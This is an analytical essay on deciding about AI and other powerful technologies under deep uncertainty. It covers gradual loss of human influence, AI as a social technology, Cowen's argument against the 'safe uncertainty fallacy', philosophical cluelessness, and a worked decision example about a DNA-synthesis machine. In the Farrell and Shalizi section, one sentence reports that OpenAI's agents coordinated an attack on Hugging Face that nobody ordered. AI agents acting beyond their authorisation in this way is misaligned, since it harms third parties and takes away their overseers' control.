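People influence institutions partly by voting, buying and protesting, but also because institutions need them. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, each replacement may be sensible, and a firm or state that refuses may lose to rivals that accept. If a government raises 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike would threaten most of its income, which gives it good reason to listen. If wages supply only 10 per cent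 and AI companies most of the rest, the government could ignore the strike. Some oil-rich states, which live on exports and hardly tax their citizens, already show how this can weaken people's influence over their rulers.

People also could not easily use one kind of influence to recover another. Those who had lost their economic importance would have less money for political campaigns, and AI systems might produce much of the news and entertainment they relied on to understand events. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, a form of lock-in that could happen without a coup or an AI rebellion.

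This would undermine societies' ability to correct errors, because Lindblom's watchdogs need some way to make others respond. Parliament could ignore the handloom weavers because it did not need their votes and factory owners no longer needed their skill. In the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, most people might be in the weavers' position even while services improved and every official measure of performance rose.

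One reply is that institutions will still need people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of deciding what AI systems should do and checking that they do it, much as factory workers came to supervise machines. They think market forces will favour this because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. However, they also say that where people must approve every decision, approval tends to become a formality, or the firm loses to a less careful competitor. They hope audits and monitoring will work better, but competition could weaken those too.

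Another reply is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote and own property. The example is less reassuring if a whole population stops being economically useful, because pensioners' rights are upheld by soldiers, judges and tax officials whose work governments still need. AI advisers might also help people notice what they were losing and organise against it, provided that the advisers served their users and not the companies that built them.

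Competition makes the mechanism identified by Kulveit and colleagues plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how far it would go. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with them less than it seems. They consider concentrated power, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy more important than a takeover by machines, and differ mainly in thinking that such changes are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

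### AI as another market or bureaucracy

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that a system beyond people's control would be new. Their *AI as Social Technology* (Knight Institute, 2026), which builds on their work with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, compares AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracy. They call all four social technologies, systematic ways of reorganising relations among people.

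Large societies are too complicated for anyone to understand in detail, so social technologies work with summaries. The price of bread reflects the weather, wages and fuel costs, but the shopper sees only the price. A census reduces millions of lives to a few tables. A large language model summarises an enormous body of writing in a form that people can question and use to produce new text. Farrell and Shalizi argue that someone who asks it for advice is dealing indirectly with the many people who wrote that text, although she seems to be talking to a machine.

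On this view, the upheaval some people expect from AI began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. Markets and bureaucracies allowed millions of strangers to cooperate, but they destroyed older ways of life and often operated without regard for the people they harmed. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to relieve some problems, worsen others and create new ones. They think that nobody can predict the consequences but that social scientists and computer scientists can study them as they happen.

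The comparison corrects the habit of treating AI as a single creature with a plan, but it fits the breach of Hugging Face less well. Although Farrell and Shalizi think it is a mistake to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, OpenAI's agents, however they are best described, coordinated an attack that nobody had ordered. Markets can also do damage that nobody intends. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators then introduced new automatic halts in trading.

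Farrell and Shalizi's account is more useful for harms that are harder to see than a crash. Training a statistical model to do well on average improves its results in common situations but worsens them in rare ones, and the model may not flag unusual cases. If a benefits office uses such a model, most claimants may get quicker decisions, but a claimant whose circumstances hardly appear in the training data may get a wrong one. The office's average error rate could still fall, so its managers would have little reason to look for the mistake.

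## If the long run cannot be foreseen, what should be done?

Governments and companies have to decide what to do with new technologies while people still disagree about their long-run effects. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks ignorance about those effects is a reason to go ahead. He was writing about AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, but most of his argument would apply to any powerful technology.

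### Cowen's argument

The argument has roughly six steps:

1. Nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come, and nobody today is good at predicting the effects of radical technologies beyond the short term.
2. Every specific story about the distant future is therefore improbable, including the one in which AI destroys humanity.
3. Stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories of adjustment, so people who argue about the future for long enough become too pessimistic.
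4. Standing still is impossible. Most Americans alive today have known only physical safety and fairly slow technological change, and that calm is ending whatever anyone decides about AI.
5. Going ahead at least brings benefits, such as help with other dangers, while waiting might hand the lead to China.
6. People should therefore "take the plunge".

Cowen does not reject all precautions. He supports research on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

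His claim about printing is mostly right, since popes foresaw heretical books but hardly anyone foresaw the wider effects. He is also partly right about stories. In 1900 anyone could have described a car running over a child, but few could have described breath tests or seat-belt laws. But cars did go on to run over a great many children. When a story is easy to tell, that is a reason to discount its vividness, but not a reason to think the event less likely.

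### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but it would be odd to conclude there was nothing to worry about.

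Alexander considers three ways to rescue Cowen's argument. One is to start from a low base rate, since people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming and none has killed everyone. Alexander answers with a different comparison class. About a dozen times in the human family, a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one, and the older species died out each time, which gives a base rate near 100 per cent. This is doubtful biology, because some of those species lived side by side for hundreds of thousands of years, but Alexander needs the example only to show that anyone who relies on a base rate has to defend the choice of comparison class. That choice is harder for a machine that might outthink its makers than for a new fertiliser, which resembles many earlier ones.

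Counting scenarios does not give a reliable estimate of the risk either, because there is no reason to think the scenarios are equally likely. If someone lists a hundred ways the starship's visit could end, and the aliens kill everyone in only one of them, it does not follow that the risk is 1 per cent. Adding a hundred more harmless endings to the list would halve that estimate.

The remaining option is to assume there is no danger until somebody proves there is. Alexander recalls doctors saying early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, although nobody had yet studied the question.

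Alexander is also wrong to say that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Suppose an observer has no idea what colour the next book taken from a shelf will be. By Alexander's rule, the chances that it is red, blue or green are 50 per cent each, which adds up to 150 per cent. A probability, whether high or low, cannot be derived from ignorance alone. Ignorance should make both confident optimists and confident pessimists less confident.

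Cowen's argument also fails to cover dangers that arrive quickly. He admits that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly. Engineers can often show that a proposed reactor might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will affect politics in fifty years. Similarly, what people failed to foresee about printing has no bearing on the risk that a machine might cause a catastrophe soon after somebody switches it on. People can only find out whether a particular technology is dangerous in this way by studying how it works. Cowen advises his readers not to get drawn into arguments about the technical details of AI, which is bad advice if the danger depends on them.

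### What survives of Cowen's case

Alexander's objection applies to Cowen's dismissal of extinction but not to his claim that standing still is impossible. If every option is uncertain, uncertainty cannot count against only one of them. Delaying a technology is also risky, because people may go without a cure or a less careful rival may build the technology first.

Cowen made a more careful argument of this kind years earlier, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). He imagines a terrorist about to set off a nuclear bomb in Manhattan. Nobody can calculate how stopping the bomber would affect the world in 500 years. It would change who is born, and one of those people might be another Hitler. But it would save millions of lives now, and the distant future is unpredictable either way. Cowen concludes that people should give special weight to large effects they can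 foresee, such as curing smallpox or preventing a nuclear explosion, and less weight to small ones.

The best version of his case is therefore that people should go ahead with a technology when its near-term benefits are large and clear, careful study has found no plausible way it could cause a catastrophe, and delay would also do harm. Vague fears about what it might do to society in a century should not stop it. This seems right for most inventions, and it would have been right for printing.

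But Cowen's 2006 article also gives reasons for caution. He gives special weight to large effects, such as preventing a disaster, and says that even slight knowledge about a major consequence should guide a decision. In his example, generals must choose between two landing beaches that seem equally good, except that one would be better in a windstorm. They should choose that beach even if a storm is very unlikely. By the same reasoning, a small but real chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe should count for a lot.

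He also thinks people should hold their policies tentatively. A view with a 2 per cent chance of being right may be the best available if each rival has a 1.5 per cent chance, but it is still almost certainly wrong. Anyone who believes this should want to be able to change course, which is usually impossible after a drastic step.

### "We will adapt" is also a forecast

Cowen says nobody can predict the long-run effects of AI, but he also predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. In *Thinking about Life with AI*, a post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, Justin Weinberg points out that it is already a bold prediction to say that AI will disrupt most people's lives and have effects as unpredictable as fire's.

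The same difficulty affects anyone who tells people not to worry because societies adapt. That is also a long-range forecast, of the kind people have tested least. Even judging the past requires something like a forecast. Cowen says that anyone replaying history would choose to have the printing press, but being sure of that would require knowing how the last five centuries would have gone without it.

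A defender of adaptation can fairly answer that this forecast is broad and doesn't depend on the details. But the defender can then no longer claim that nobody can say anything about the long run. Pessimists can also make broad forecasts, for example that someone will eventually use a weapon that is available to millions of people.

Both sides then need evidence. The optimist can point to safer roads and the recovery from ozone damage, but those were harms that people could notice, survive and reverse. She also has to argue that the same will be true of harms from the next technology.

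### Cluelessness

Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the worry that people know too little about the consequences of their actions to choose between actions on that basis. James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) summarizes his argument. Many actions affect which people come into existence, and those people affect others, without end. The consequences that anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny share of the total. If only the actual consequences count, hardly anyone could know whether an action was right, and it would be unclear even whether Hitler did wrong in starting the Holocaust. Lenman considers this absurd and concludes that consequentialism is false.

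The philosopher Hilary Greaves answers part of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). Her example is helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, so some couples conceive a child at a different moment and have a different child. It would be convenient if such effects faded like ripples on a pond, but they multiply, because each child goes on to affect more people. (Tarsney's model, in which differences fade, is about whether one particular improvement lasts, not about these random changes.)

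No one can rely on the good and bad effects to balance out, either. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total after *n* effects will be, on average, about √(2*n*/π) units from zero. That is about 8 units after a hundred effects and 800 after a million, which is far more than the good of helping one old lady.

However, nobody has any reason to expect the total of the unforeseeable effects to be positive rather than negative. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The two possibilities cancel out in the expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The helper can still choose based on the foreseeable effects, and so should help.

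This answer depends on giving possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to prefer one over another. The book of unknown colour shows that people cannot apply this principle everywhere, but Greaves thinks it is clearly right for pairs of stories that exactly mirror each other. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can prove the principle, but argues that practical reasoning of any kind would be impossible without it.

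Complex cluelessness is harder. In these cases, people have some reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects and different reasons to expect the opposite, with no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Outside funding might also make governments less willing to provide health care themselves. These arguments don't mirror each other, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

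A research agency choosing between two equally good laboratories for the same project faces simple cluelessness about the distant future, and can choose the cheaper one. An agency deciding whether to publish a method for altering viruses faces complex cluelessness, because publication would help both vaccine makers and attackers. It can't ignore those effects just because they are uncertain. It has to look for evidence about which effect is larger, or for a way to publish that helps vaccine makers more than attackers.

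*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. *Clues for Consequentialists* is more hopeful, arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, even if nobody can trace the results of a single act. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, notes that the problem may also threaten moral theories other than consequentialism, and any theory that gives some weight to consequences has to deal with it.

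Foreseeable effects can still settle a hard case if they are large enough. Cowen compares this to judging Mozart against Beethoven. Someone who thinks them roughly equal need not change her mind if a short piano piece by Beethoven turns up, but she probably would if fifty symphonies as good as his Fifth did. Similarly, a slightly cheaper gadget is a poor reason to accept a technology with deeply uncertain effects, but saving a million lives may be a good one.

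### Four ways to decide about one machine

Suppose a company has invented a cheap desktop machine that makes DNA to order. Doctors could use it to develop treatments, but terrorists might be able to use it to make a dangerous germ. The company can sell it to everyone, sell it only to licensed laboratories, or withhold it. The table gives hypothetical figures for how many thousands of lives each choice would save over ten years, compared with withholding the machine.

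| What happens | Sell to everyone | License | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| A natural epidemic | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| The machine is easy to misuse, and terrorists use it | −5,000 | −100 | 0 |

**Expected value.** If the chance of a natural epidemic is 5 per cent and the chance of misuse is *q*, selling to everyone saves 145 − 5,100*q* thousand lives on average, and licensing saves 97 − 160*q* thousand. Selling to everyone is better if *q* is below about 1 per cent, and licensing is better if *q* is between about 1 and 60 per cent. Above that, both lose lives on average. So the company has to know whether the chance of misuse is nearer 0.1 or 3 per cent, which it could not learn from a short record without attacks.

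Greaves considers several rules for choosing when the evidence supports a range of probabilities, here 0.1 to 3 per cent. Under the most permissive, the company could choose any option that no single alternative beats at every probability in the range, so it could either sell to everyone or license. The strictest would forbid any option that some alternative beats at even one probability in the range, which would rule out every option. Under a third rule, it would be indeterminate whether selling to everyone or licensing was permissible. Greaves thinks this third rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, although she notes that people choose careers and governments set taxes under similar uncertainty without being paralysed. Withholding is impermissible under all three rules because licensing has a higher expected value at every probability in the range, so the company can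 reject withholding even if it doesn't know which option is best.

**Precaution.** People who favour precaution think that when an action might cause grave harm, those who want to take it should have to show that it is safe. One strict version is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Given the figures in the table, a company following this rule would withhold the machine.

But those figures include no deaths from withholding the machine. Suppose that 8 million people would die in the natural epidemic without it, compared with 7 million if the company sells to everyone and 7.2 million if it licenses. Withholding now has the worst possible outcome of the three choices, and under the same rule the company should sell to everyone. The additional deaths under withholding are an example of the hidden victims of caution that Wildavsky warned about. A precautionary rule is of little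 use until people agree which deaths to count.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed **robust decision-making**, a set of methods for choosing policies when nobody can agree on probabilities. With these methods, analysts often look for an option that does acceptably well across many possible futures. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes the aim as finding the option that gives a "good enough" outcome in the widest set of circumstances.

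*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* illustrates the procedure with flood walls. Analysts test each design against many futures, see where it fails, and think of better designs. They then add futures that reveal important differences between the designs, and repeat the process until they understand the trade-offs.

The company might decide that a choice is acceptable if it never leads to more than 250,000 more deaths than the best choice for that future. Selling to everyone could lead to 5 million more deaths and withholding to 1 million more, but licensing never leads to more than 200,000 more, so only licensing passes. If the company lowers the limit to 100,000, none of the three choices passes. It might then create a new choice by adding to the licensing plan a promise to lend vaccine makers extra machines during an epidemic. If that raises the number of lives licensing saves in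 a natural epidemic from 800,000 to 920,000, the new choice passes.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss in *Tough enough?* whether such methods tacitly rely on probabilities. The worry is reasonable, since the company left out a future in which the machine cures every disease, presumably because it thought this improbable. They also ask why anyone should settle for an acceptable result instead of the best one. A partial answer is that the company can't identify the best choice without the probabilities it lacks.

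Licensing the machine keeps the decision reversible, because the company can sell it to everyone later but can't get all the machines back once it has. If the chance of misuse is 2 per cent, and two years of tests in licensed laboratories would show for certain whether the machine is easy to misuse, the company could wait for the results. It could then sell to everyone if the machine isn't easy to misuse and continue licensing if it is. If the delay reduces the extra benefit of general sale by a fifth, this plan saves about 132,000 lives on average, compared with about 94,000 for licensing permanently and 43,000 for selling to everyone at once.

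Waiting for the tests is better than selling immediately whenever the chance of misuse is above about 0.2 per cent, so the company doesn't need a very precise estimate of that chance to decide to test first. Real tests would be less reliable than those in this example, and a temporary licence might become permanent if the licensed laboratories lobbied to keep competitors out.

### Where the rules agree

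A company that puts the chance of misuse at 2 per cent would license the machine, at least at first, whether it was maximising expected value, looking for a robust choice or trying to keep its options open. A precautionary company that measured harm relative to withholding the machine would prefer not to sell at all, but it would still prefer licensing to general sale. All of these companies would test the machine before doing anything irreversible. They would also all sell a better bicycle pump to anyone who wanted one, because nobody can describe a plausible way for a better pump to cause a catastrophe.

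The agreement about the DNA machine depends on the figures. Licensing looks good because it keeps most of the benefit and prevents almost all of the harm. If licensed laboratories could deliver only a tenth of the benefit, selling to everyone would have the higher expected value unless the chance of misuse exceeded about 2.7 per cent. Licensing would then also fail the robustness test, because it would save 920,000 fewer lives in a natural epidemic.

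Cowen's claim that standing still is impossible is a good objection to withholding the machine forever, but a weaker one to licensing it for two years. The objection to licensing becomes stronger if a foreign rival is about to sell the same machine without restrictions. Licensing might then gain the company only a few months, which would save lives only if people used them to screen DNA orders and prepare vaccine factories.
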